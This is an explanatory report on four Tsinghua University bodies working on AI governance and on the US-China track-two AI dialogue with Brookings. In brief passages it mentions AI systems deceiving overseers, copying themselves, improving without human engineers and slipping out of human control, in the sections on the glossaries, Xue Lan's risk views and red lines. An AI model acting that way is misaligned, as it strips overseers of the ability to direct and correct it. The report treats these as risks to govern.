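# Tsinghua University's AI governance bodies compared: Schwarzman College, I-AIIG, CISS and AIR

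## Schwarzman College and the Institute for AI International Governance

Tsinghua University in Beijing has several bodies that work on artificial intelligence and its risks. Outsiders often confuse four of them because the same people appear under different titles. Schwarzman College is a residential college that offers a one-year master's degree. The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a policy research institute. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a security think tank whose discussions with the Brookings Institution in Washington include AI. The Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) is a technical institute whose founding dean is the computer scientist Ya-Qin Zhang.

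AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that societies use to steer how AI is built and used. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A track-two dialogue is a series of unofficial talks between experts and former officials of two countries; talks between the governments themselves are track one. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies or tests risks from advanced AI and deals with its counterparts abroad.

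### Schwarzman College

The American financier Stephen A. Schwarzman established the Schwarzman Scholars programme in 2013. Its students live at Schwarzman College, the programme's home at Tsinghua, while they take a Master of Global Affairs. The programme is fully funded and admits up to 200 people a year. Its tenth class graduated on 28 June 2026 with 144 members from 38 countries (Schwarzman Scholars, 2026). By then the programme had more than 1,300 alumni. Donors and former students attended its tenth-anniversary reunion in Beijing in April 2026 (Schwarzman Scholars, 2026).

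The college and the scholarship programme have separate heads. As of June 2026, Xue Lan, a scholar of science and technology policy, was dean of the college, David Pan was its executive dean, and Amy Celico was executive director of Schwarzman Scholars.

The curriculum focuses on global affairs, China and leadership. All students take a course on global affairs, including its governance and ethical problems, another on social and institutional change in contemporary China, and four credits of leadership courses. In the "Deep Dive" course, students go on a week-long field trip. Past destinations have included Shenzhen for high technology and Hangzhou for e-commerce. Students end the year with a capstone project, done alone or in a group.

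None of the core courses outlined in Schwarzman Scholars' *Global Affairs* is about AI. The outline describes electives only by field, mainly public policy, economics and business, and international studies, so they could include an AI course. Students may also take courses in Tsinghua's other English-language master's programmes, including law and public policy, and the outline doesn't rule out a capstone on AI. Individual students therefore have plenty of room to work on AI, but the college's published curriculum and announcements include no standing AI research programme.

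Schwarzman College's visible AI work consists of talks. Fabrizio Hochschild-Drummond, a former United Nations under-secretary-general, spoke on Thursday 22 May. The sign-up notice, Schwarzman College's *International AI Governance*, gives no year, but the weekday fits 2025. The college offered 100 seats to students and staff of Tsinghua and Peking University. Kai-Fu Lee, the AI entrepreneur and former president of Google China, followed on Friday 10 April, a date that fits 2026, at an event with 70 seats. Schwarzman College's *AI in a Multipolar World* lists subjects for his talk including open-source models, the prospects of emerging economies and what leadership means when technology and power are hard to separate. The college asked outside guests at both events to leave promptly afterwards because the building is a dormitory.

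A student who heard both speakers would have learned about AI governance from UN and industry perspectives. But a visiting speaker's talk doesn't commit the college to a view or produce a report. Anyone looking for a Tsinghua position on AI policy has to look elsewhere on campus.

### The Institute for AI International Governance

Tsinghua approved I-AIIG in April 2020 as a "university-level" institute, meaning it does not belong to a single school or department. Xue Lan heads it, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao chairs its academic committee. As of mid-2026, Yang Bin, vice chancellor of the Tsinghua University Council, chaired its governing board, and its vice deans included Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian.

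I-AIIG says it researches the theory of global AI governance and the policy needs that arise from it. Its stated aims are to raise Tsinghua's academic influence and policy leadership, and to provide intellectual support for China's engagement in the field. The second aim matters when interpreting the institute's work, because I-AIIG does not present itself as neutral between national approaches.

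I-AIIG's academic papers are closer to public administration than to the study of extreme risk. One featured on its website finds that citizens contact the government less often when AI systems answer them, and that the drop is larger with systems that learn than with systems that follow fixed rules. Other papers ask what the public expects of AI and why some governments adopt it faster than others. The institute also writes with industry. I-AIIG and Alibaba's *全球人工智能治理与中国方案（征求意见稿）*, a consultation draft on global AI governance and China's approach to it, argues that more than a year of experience with generative AI had given China a basic consensus and a framework for governing it. Alibaba builds large models, so it helped make the case for rules that apply to its own business.

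#### From an annual overview to an index

In its annual overview, *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (November 2025), I-AIIG bluntly argued that AI governance in general had acquired a "superficial prosperity". It said that summits and declarations had multiplied, but most results were only non-binding principles, and technology companies' voluntary commitments had not become enforceable limits.

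The overview traced the gap between AI and its governance to four tensions:

- The technology keeps changing, while regulation depends on stable knowledge.
- Policymakers treat development and governance as opposites, so that governance comes second.
- States that see AI as a strategic asset loosen their own rules and build alliances instead of accepting common ones.
- The tools for assessing and regulating AI are too weak for the job, and no shared yardstick exists.

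Based on the last point, I-AIIG recommended creating a quantitative measure to compare how countries govern AI. It expected the measure to help each country find its weak spots and to attract funding for neglected work such as safety technology.

The World AI Capacity Index appears to be the result, though I-AIIG has not made the connection explicit. Xue presented a consultation draft in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) explains that the draft defines AI capacity as a country's ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. The index covers three aspects of development (knowledge creation, technology diffusion and value generation) and three of governance (strategic governance, regulatory capacity and adaptive learning). It combines all six in one model instead of scoring development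 and governance separately.

The draft used data from 92 countries and found large disparities in capability. In many countries development was ahead of governance, and regulatory institutions and participation in international standards were unevenly spread. These findings are plausible, and the institute had reached the same conclusions eight months earlier, before it had an index. A combined score depends heavily on its weights. If technology diffusion counts for a lot and regulatory capacity for little, a country with strong companies and weak regulation will rank high. Reversing the weights would reverse the ranking. I-AIIG announced the draft without giving country scores or weights, so readers can't judge from the announcement how China or any other country ranked.

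#### The yearly forum

I-AIIG's most regular public event is the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. I-AIIG has published reports on the 2021, 2022 and 2023 forums. The 2025 forum met in Melbourne that November under the theme "Inclusive AI: Who Builds, Who Benefits?". I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025) lists Tsinghua's co-hosts as the University of Melbourne, the National University of Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. A Tsinghua University account, apparently of the same forum, describes a plenary and seven panels over two days. Xue chaired the plenary as dean of I-AIIG.

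The next forum took place in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, with the same hosts apart from Melbourne. It had two high-level dialogues and four panels, on subjects including law, education and child welfare, according to Legal Daily's *2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026). Yang Bin gave Tsinghua's opening address and spoke mostly about education, including Tsinghua's help in building more than 70,000 AI-assisted courses at universities across China. Harry Shum, chairman of the Hong Kong university's council, wanted governance principles turned into clear legal frameworks, lines of responsibility and practical standards, according to 谢's Xinhua report *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026).

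#### Work with the United Nations

In April 2026 Tsinghua and the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research and teaching arm, launched a joint hub on ethical and responsible AI. I-AIIG hosts the hub on Tsinghua's campus, and Liang Zheng coordinates it with Jaimee Stuart of UNU's institute in Macau. According to I-AIIG's *United Nations University and Tsinghua University Launch the UNU Hub* (2026), the hub's research will cover risk monitoring, ethical evaluation and governance frameworks, with particular attention to the Global South. The hub also plans to offer UN internships and a dual master's degree. If the degree goes ahead, I-AIIG will teach master's students who want international careers, and the division between Schwarzman College's teaching role and I-AIIG's research role will be less clear.

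On 6 July 2026 the institute went to Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings governments and other parties together under a UN mandate. There it ran an official side event with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Nearly 200 people came, by the count of I-AIIG (2026). Xue made three proposals:

- Protect the open principles of the international scientific community. Xue objected in particular to excluding researchers because of their nationality.
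- Set up "safe zones" in which scientists from rival countries can work together on subjects such as AI safety.
- Spend more on joint research, exchanges and the sharing of knowledge, especially with developing countries.

Xue also asked national AI safety research institutions to work more closely together. In its own overview a few months earlier, the institute had described the Dialogue and the UN's new scientific panel as largely advisory and expected their lack of decision-making authority to limit their influence. Taking part is still a reasonable choice, since an advisory forum lets a university institute participate, which a treaty negotiation would not.

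### Xue Lan's posts and views

Xue earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University and taught at George Washington University before returning to China in 1996. He was dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2008 to 2018, according to SCAI's *Lan XUE* (2025). He holds many current posts, most of which the University of Hong Kong (HKU) listed in a biography for a conference in April 2026.

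| Post | Kind of post | Date of listing | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean of Schwarzman College | University, teaching | June 2026 | Schwarzman Scholars |
| Dean of I-AIIG | University, policy research | July 2026 | I-AIIG |
| Director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy | University, policy research | April 2026 | HKU |
| Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet | Government advice | April 2026 | HKU |
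| Chair of the National Expert Committee on Next Generation AI Governance | Government advice | April 2026 | HKU |
| Member of the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration | United Nations | April 2026 | HKU |
| Non-resident senior fellow at Brookings | Foreign think tank | April 2026 | HKU |

Some biographies call Xue the "director" of I-AIIG and others the "dean", but both titles refer to the same post. Xue's two government posts are advisory and don't make him a spokesman for Beijing, but they do mean that foreign audiences are hearing from someone the Chinese government consults on AI governance.

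Xue stated his views on risk most clearly in an interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published at the end of July 2026 and translated by Pekingnology (2026). He divides AI risks into three kinds: misuse, loss of control, and disruption of society as a whole. Loss of control worries him most. He thinks misuse and loss of control have already begun to appear, while social disruption is only starting because society has not yet adopted AI on a large scale. He insists that humanity keep ultimate control of AI systems and says that people must avoid the stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers. When asked whether a pause in development could work, he described that danger again without answering yes or no.

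Much of the interview praises China's leadership and the Party's foresight, as one would expect in that newspaper, but the warning about loss of control is harder to explain by where the interview appeared.

Xue is known for the idea of "agile governance", which he explained to the podcaster Kaiser Kuo in mid-2026. He argues that if regulators review all the evidence and consult everyone before issuing a complete set of rules, the technology will have changed by the time they finish. They should instead act early, accept gaps and revise the rules later, and they should stop treating companies as opponents. Kuo, in *Agile Governance*, asks whether this can work outside China's political system. The approach is also harder to defend for some risks than for others. Gaps are tolerable when the harm is a misleading chatbot, but much less so when it is loss of control, which Xue ranks as the most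 worrying risk, because regulators may not get a chance to fix the rules afterwards. Xue does make an exception to light penalties where there is clear danger to the public interest, but that doesn't settle what regulators should do before anything has gone wrong.

Xue also doubts that better models will transform society by themselves. In a speech published that July in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue (2026) compared today's language models to early car engines. Cars changed society only once there were roads, petrol stations, insurance and traffic laws, and AI needs its own equivalents, such as liability rules, audits and redesigned workplaces. He told *People's Daily* in the same month that a new technology can now hit society like a tsunami. The two statements are consistent, since institutions that take decades to build are a problem when the technology arrives sooner.

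### In which capacity? Capitol Hill and the Kass dialogue

On 30 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill about existential risks from AI. Xue spoke there with Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Sanders asked whether the world had come together on AI as it had on nuclear war and pandemics. Xue replied that efforts so far were fragmented and not very effective, according to the transcript in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). He blamed uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and geopolitics.

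Sanders then asked what China was doing. Xue described agile governance and a step-by-step approach that began with principles, moved on to laws on data and cybersecurity, and then added specific rules, such as those for generative AI. He conceded that the system still had weaknesses. He rejected the idea of an AI race between the United States and China and proposed joint work on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. A shorter account, I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), adds shared systems for monitoring risk to these proposals. Three months later, in *People's Daily*, Xue said there was little reason to expect more from the United States for the present, which is compatible with his proposal for joint work.

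Both I-AIIG accounts bill Xue solely as dean of I-AIIG. This is weaker evidence than a programme from the senator's office would be, because an institute will naturally use its own title for its dean. Kuo, who has worked with the college for years, introduced Xue first as dean of Schwarzman College and mentioned the Sanders meeting only afterwards. The answers are better evidence, because they dealt with Chinese regulation and international mechanisms, which are the subject of I-AIIG and the national expert committee, and had nothing to do with running a master's programme. It is fair to call this an I-AIIG appearance rather than a Schwarzman College one, even though Xue is also the college's dean.

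On 14 June 2026 Zack Kass, a former head of go-to-market at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spoke at Tsinghua about AI and human potential. He argued that the falling cost of machine intelligence matters more than the improvement in models, and that intelligence may become a utility like electricity. Xue answered that markets and technical capability should not alone determine AI's direction, and that governance should help people decide what future they want from AI.

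I-AIIG's *OpenAI former Head of Go-To-Market Zack Kass Visits Tsinghua University* (2026) lists Xue under both deanships, but Schwarzman College neither hosted nor organised the event. I-AIIG and Tsinghua's Center for Science and Technology Development and Governance organised it at the School of Public Policy and Management. Zhu Xufeng, dean of the school and director of the center, opened it. Afterwards, Kass visited I-AIIG and met Yang Bin.

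As dean of both bodies, Xue has a say in each and can easily pass a guest or an idea from one to the other. Hochschild-Drummond, who spoke at the college, has also visited I-AIIG. Yang Bin, who chairs I-AIIG's board, is another link, having been master of ceremonies at the Schwarzman reunion in April 2026. But these links don't amount to a joint budget, joint staff or a joint research programme, and neither body has announced any of these. I-AIIG's website links to AIR, CISS and the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy but not to Schwarzman College, which is weak evidence by itself but consistent with the rest.

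I-AIIG has clearer working ties to the School of Public Policy and Management. Xue was the school's dean for a decade, Liang Zheng is a professor there, and Zhu Xufeng launched a framework for governing AI agents at I-AIIG's Shanghai forum in July 2026.

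## The Center for International Security and Strategy and its AI dialogue with Brookings

CISS opened on 7 November 2018 as a university think tank on international strategy and security. Its founding chair, Fu Ying, is a career diplomat. The biography accompanying Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* lists posts as vice foreign minister, ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, and chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. As of November 2025 the director was Da Wei, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua. AI is only one of the centre's subjects. Its researchers have also done fieldwork in Cambodia and Laos on how countries share the Mekong's waters.

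I-AIIG studies how governments should regulate AI and how the public responds to it. CISS researchers ask whether a faulty AI warning could start a war, whether a machine should be allowed to choose a target, and how China or the United States would tell a malfunction from an attack.

The centre works closely with the Chinese government. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 members of its AI team, including two retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University, and says others prefer not to be identified. The dialogue is therefore unofficial in the sense that participants can't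 commit their government, but they may well have contact with it.

The centre also works with foreign organisations other than Brookings. On 3 April 2025 it held an online dialogue with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank. According to CISS (2025), the two themes were US–China relations on AI and the spread of AI in developing countries. The centre also runs a China–Europe series with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss organisation. On 1 July 2026 staff of the UN's disarmament research institute and China's Academy of Military Sciences came to Tsinghua for a seminar on military AI, where they discussed whether existing international law can regulate it (CISS, 2026).

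### How the Brookings dialogue works

The dialogue grew out of a session on AI that CISS ran in July 2019 at the World Peace Forum, an annual security meeting at Tsinghua. Brookings staff then asked Fu about a US–China dialogue. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS and a vice dean of I-AIIG, gave this account at a webinar in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The first round took place in October 2019.

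Chris Meserole, who helped start the project at Brookings, gave two reasons for it. One was the fear that two countries building military AI without talking would misread each other and drift into a conflict neither wanted. The other was the hope that norms on AI might start between two powers and spread outward, as he thought norms on nuclear weapons had.

Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, credit Fu and John Allen, a retired general and then president of Brookings, with starting the project. Both were still involved in the fifth round, held by video on 30 October 2021, where Fu stressed China's commitment to the healthy development of AI, according to CISS. By January 2025, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, had led the American team for about two years. Xiao Qian and Da Wei have since represented CISS at the meetings. In mid-2026,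 R. David Edelman of Brookings appeared with Xiao at a UN conference in Geneva as her American counterpart.

Two private bodies funded the dialogue, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which was founded by the Australian Andrew Forrest, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams met about twice a year in third countries and moved online during the pandemic. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026. Each side kept a fairly stable core of experts, but total attendance grew from more than 20 in October 2021 to more than 30 in Bali in June 2024 (CISS, 2024) and over 40 in Munich in February 2026 (CISS, 2026).

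| Round | Date | Place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | First six glossary terms |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | Terms, scenarios, cooperation on governance |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | Catastrophic risks of advanced AI, disinformation |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | Terms for AI risks |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | Tiers of risk, loss of control, AI and nuclear weapons |
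| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, biological and nuclear security |

Brookings describes the subject of the dialogue as AI and "national security", while CISS describes the same meetings as being about AI and "international security". The series is separate from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are meetings of scientists.

The early rounds dealt mostly with weapons. The agenda was broader in Venice, where one session covered the catastrophic risks of advanced AI and another covered disinformation (CISS, 2024). A year later in Dubai, the experts ran an exercise on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). CISS had thus moved some way towards the questions about frontier AI that I-AIIG also studies.

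### Memos, scenarios and weapons

Before the first rounds, each team wrote memos for the other on how it understood the technology. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If American officers believe that the Chinese military doesn't understand these failures and will deploy unsafe systems, they have a reason to cut corners on safety themselves, and vice versa. An accurate memo from the other side weakens that reason, though it can't prove that the other side's armed forces will act on what its scholars know.

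The teams also had few real cases of military AI to discuss, so they used hypothetical ones. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, began with simple scenarios, including an accident with an AI-enabled conventional weapon. Later, when the teams met in person, Chinese and American experts played on the same side. Schneider avoided saying which country had caused the accident, so that nobody had to defend their own government. The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most. Xiao and Zhu list other cases, including large language models that advise commanders in battle and autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean.

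By spring 2024 the two teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, in particular distinction (attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians) and proportionality (expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with military gain). They also agreed that such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

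These understandings are not binding, and the second doesn't settle the hardest question, which is what counts as "appropriate" oversight, so two countries can both accept it and mean very different things.

### One glossary or two?

The teams responded to this problem by compiling glossaries. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and they settled on 25 for joint work. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) describes two parallel glossaries, each written by one side, though people in the project sometimes speak of a common one. The first American version came out on 30 August 2024. Brookings added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) explains that the additions began with 20 candidate terms about risk, of which each side defined nine.

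The two sides define autonomous weapons differently. In the American glossary, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can stop it. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) follows a Chinese government paper that divides these weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, operates without human intervention for the whole mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that humans cannot predict.

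A drone that finds and destroys radar stations by itself, but that its operator can recall, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It is not an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition, because the operator can stop it. If the two presidents signed a ban on "autonomous weapons" without defining the term, American lawyers could take it to cover that drone, while Chinese lawyers could take it to cover only a category so narrow that hardly any military would want such a weapon.

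"Loss of control" has a similar problem. For the American experts, it means that humans can't direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because the system deceives them or copies itself. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry, which appeared as CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li found no established definition in Chinese writing and proposed one with two parts. Control is lost if humans can't effectively oversee and intervene in the system, which is close to the American view, but also if the system fails to pursue the goals humans intended. Read literally, the second part covers an ordinary malfunction that an operator could end by switching the system off. Li's entry also includes terrorists using AI to learn how to make chemical or nuclear weapons, which Western writers usually call misuse.

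So if the two governments agreed to warn each other about every loss of control, Chinese officials might expect many more calls than American officials thought they had to make. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who worked on the terms, said the aim was to find out why the definitions differ. That is a sensible aim for a dialogue between scholars, but the governments will still need to settle on one wording before they can sign an agreement.

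### The five essays of June 2026

In June 2026 CISS published five essays that draw on the dialogue. Three CISS researchers and two members of the wider team, from Tongji University and Peking University, wrote them. The collection is a Chinese view of the subject, and Brookings did not co-write it.

Two of the essays are about where cooperation could start. Xiao Qian argues that neither country can handle AI-enabled cyberattacks or biological weapons alone, and asks Washington to stop treating every AI question as part of a rivalry. Sun Chenghao wants Britain, France and Russia to join the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, and wants experts to discuss whether it should extend to other strategic weapons. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and would rather break those systems down into steps and look for red lines at each one.

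Qi Haotian's essay on military AI helps explain why the steps matter. AI can affect a nuclear decision without launching a weapon, because it may already have filtered the intelligence, identified the incoming objects and ranked the options before a president sees anything. A rule that leaves the last decision to a human does little to regulate these earlier stages.

Qi also proposes an emergency channel that the two militaries would use to establish whether a dangerous AI anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, leaving the question of blame for later. A first message might contain the time of the incident, the sector affected, any signs of fakery and the steps taken to contain it. Dong Ting makes a related proposal to give both governments a few hours to check a suspicious video before either responds to it politically. In the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took almost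 12 hours to reach Kennedy and be decoded, and Washington and Moscow set up a hotline the next year. Qi's and Dong's proposals are modest enough to be practical, but they depend on officials responding in the middle of a crisis and believing what the other side tells them.

The remaining essay, by Lu Chuanying, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields as people do. Lu contrasts an American path that concentrates on ever stronger models with a Chinese one that spreads computing power and applications through the economy. The contrast has some basis in policy, but public statements by Chinese companies make it look less sharp. Three months later, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, pointed out that the heads of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai had begun to talk publicly about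 AGI. In January 2025, Lu had said that the current technology would not lead to AGI.

### The official talks

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and the first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) reports that the governments agreed to discuss areas of concern and their own approaches to AI risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that the meeting produced no meaningful progress. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called it "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and said that the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) draws the lesson that each delegation should combine senior officials with technical experts.

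That August the governments agreed to hold a second round, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted at the time, but it never took place under Biden. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI then lapsed until May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume them.

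The new talks began in September. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" that weekend. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and on Sunday 20 September their teams discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held a dialogue on AI. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry calls it the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, so the earlier Geneva talks don't contradict the claim.

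The planned talks did happen, but as part of a trade negotiation. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the US and China had launched a new AI dialogue. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the notice for an event on 23 November, says the two governments were moving forward with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents.

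Xiao and Zhu predicted in 2024 that official talks would take up general AI governance more readily than military AI. The Treasury and a vice premier responsible for trade lead the official channel, which seems to support their prediction. If military questions stay off the official agenda, the Brookings dialogue will remain one of the few places where Americans and Chinese discuss them regularly. Brookings was still working on these questions in September, when it published *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), which pairs an American and a Chinese view of acceptable uses.

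### How much influence has the dialogue had?

Participants in the dialogue take some credit for the Lima statement. Kahl told the January 2025 webinar that the teams had come to agree on human control of nuclear launch decisions and were proud to see the presidents endorse it. Forrest went further and traced the progress to the publication of a common glossary.

Forrest's version is hard to accept because Brookings had described the nuclear understanding in spring 2024, months before either glossary appeared, and the glossaries contain separate definitions. Kahl's more cautious version fits the dates. The idea could also have reached the two governments through the think tanks, which invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments. But the governments may already have held the idea, and neither speaker offered an account from anyone who had negotiated the statement.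 It's reasonable to conclude that the dialogue rehearsed the principle and may have made it easier to agree on, but there is no public evidence that the presidents would not have agreed without the dialogue.

The same caution applies to the emergency channel. Qi proposed one in June 2026, and Xiao suggested emergency contact points between government agencies on 3 September, less than three weeks before officials discussed a channel in New York. The timing suggests that these proposals may have influenced the officials, but others were also pressing for official contact. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the government talks to be revived, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

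Edelman doesn't claim much more than this. Asked about officials who doubt the value of such dialogues, Edelman replied that people in government rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject, but outside experts do, and that governments can take up the experts' ideas or deny any connection with them. That is a good argument for holding the talks, but deniability also makes their influence nearly impossible to measure, because a government that wants it will not say where an idea came from.

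### The difficulties

Xiao Qian said in 2025 that each new set of American sanctions made the dialogue harder, and that political tension had limited its progress. But she argued that the risks are too serious to wait for better relations, and that scholars should prepare the ground for governments that aren't ready to talk. Hass says some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others made considerable progress. He and Edelman both say the dialogue rests on mutual interest and doesn't require trust.

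Another difficulty is that the two sides have published different amounts of material. Schneider said at the webinar that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for comparable documents from China. Qi's essay partly answers this by citing calls for prudence and human control, as well as a Chinese position paper on military AI. These are statements of principle, but the American directive that Qi cites alongside them requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. That gives outsiders something more specific to check.

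In her September article, Xiao criticises American sanctions and export controls, but she also says that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the official talks and had let the Americans shape much of it. She worries that researchers may fear that an honest technical discussion will make it harder for them to travel later or cause trouble for their employers, and she wants protected meetings online or in third countries. In Geneva two months earlier, Xue Lan had asked for "safe zones" for scientists.

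## The Institute for AI Industry Research and Tsinghua's computer scientists

Since October 2023, computer scientists from China and the West have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Ya-Qin Zhang, the founding dean of AIR, helped to start. These meetings resemble the "safe zones" that Xue requested in Geneva. Most of AIR's own research, however, is about using AI in industry, medicine and science rather than safety.

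### An institute for industry

Zhang founded AIR in 2020 with Wei-Ying Ma, now a chief scientist there. Xinhua's *Tsinghua University establishes institute for AI industry research* (2020) lists its aims as upgrading industry, making breakthroughs in core AI technologies and training talent with the help of companies. Qiu Yong, then president of Tsinghua, expected it to bridge industry and academia. The mission statement in AIR's *About AIR* calls the university and enterprise "double engines for innovation" and doesn't mention safety or governance.

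Zhang spent 16 years at Microsoft, where he ran its Asian research laboratory and chaired Microsoft China, and was president of the search company Baidu from 2014 to 2019. According to Tsinghua AIR's profile *Ya-Qin Zhang*, he also sits on the boards of four public companies and chairs the Apollo alliance, a group of more than 200 partners organized around an open platform for self-driving cars. In 2022, 78% of AIR's research team also had experience of industrial research and development, according to Tsinghua AIR (2022).

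AIR's researchers work on drug discovery, healthcare, robotics, self-driving cars, language models and AI that runs on phones and other small devices. They do some of this work with companies. In its reporting on 2024, AIR names Hao Zhou as director of a joint centre with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for research on scalable large models. AIR says Yunxin Liu directs another with AsiaInfo, a telecoms software company.

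The current dean is Yang Liu, who works on language processing, healthcare and AI for science. Liu was executive dean from 2020 and became dean in 2025, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yang Liu*. The first part of the institute's 2025 report still calls Zhang dean (Tsinghua AIR (2025)), so the change probably came later that year. Biographies that call Zhang "dean of AIR" are therefore out of date, but "founding dean" is still correct. Another Yang Liu, formerly of WeBank, was an associate professor at AIR until 2025.

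AIR seems to do very little safety or governance research. Tsinghua AIR's *Research Team* summarises the careers of 30 current, former and visiting researchers, and none of the summaries lists AI safety or governance as a field. The closest is Yuanchun Li's interest in "reliable artificial intelligence". Li won an award in 2024 for work on AI that runs on devices, so "reliable" may mean software that works dependably on a phone rather than control of frontier AI. Short summaries can omit side projects, and some AIR researchers may well have written papers on model safety, but a substantial safety programme would probably appear in the summaries.

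AIR's published material on safety consists of news about IDAIS. It covered the Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London meetings, and after the London meeting it printed the whole declaration in English and Chinese. This coverage is useful to readers, but it is publicity for the founder's work rather than research by the institute.

### Zhang's own part in AI safety

Zhang has done most of his safety work in a personal capacity. He helped to found IDAIS and has been a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He also co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* on 20 May 2024. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, led the writing group, which also included Xue Lan. The paper warned that companies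 were turning to general systems that act and pursue goals by themselves, and that the risks included large-scale social harm and malicious use.

The announcement by Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management (SPPM), *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024), describes Zhang as a Tsinghua chair professor and a member of I-AIIG's academic committee, but does not mention AIR, where Zhang was still dean.

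*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, includes two of Zhang's proposals. One was continued investment in research to define "red lines", things that AI must never do or that developers must never build. The other was "safety by design", building safeguards into a system from the start instead of patching it after release.

The first proposal is modest, because paying for research on where the limits should be doesn't oblige anyone to observe them, and Zhang had already signed a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. But the research is necessary, because a rule against AI that can copy itself without human help, for example, is of little use until testers can tell whether a model can do this.

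### Five meetings and five statements

Zhang, Yao, Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first IDAIS meeting, so two of its four founders were at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a small organisation that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the series. Each meeting has produced a joint statement.

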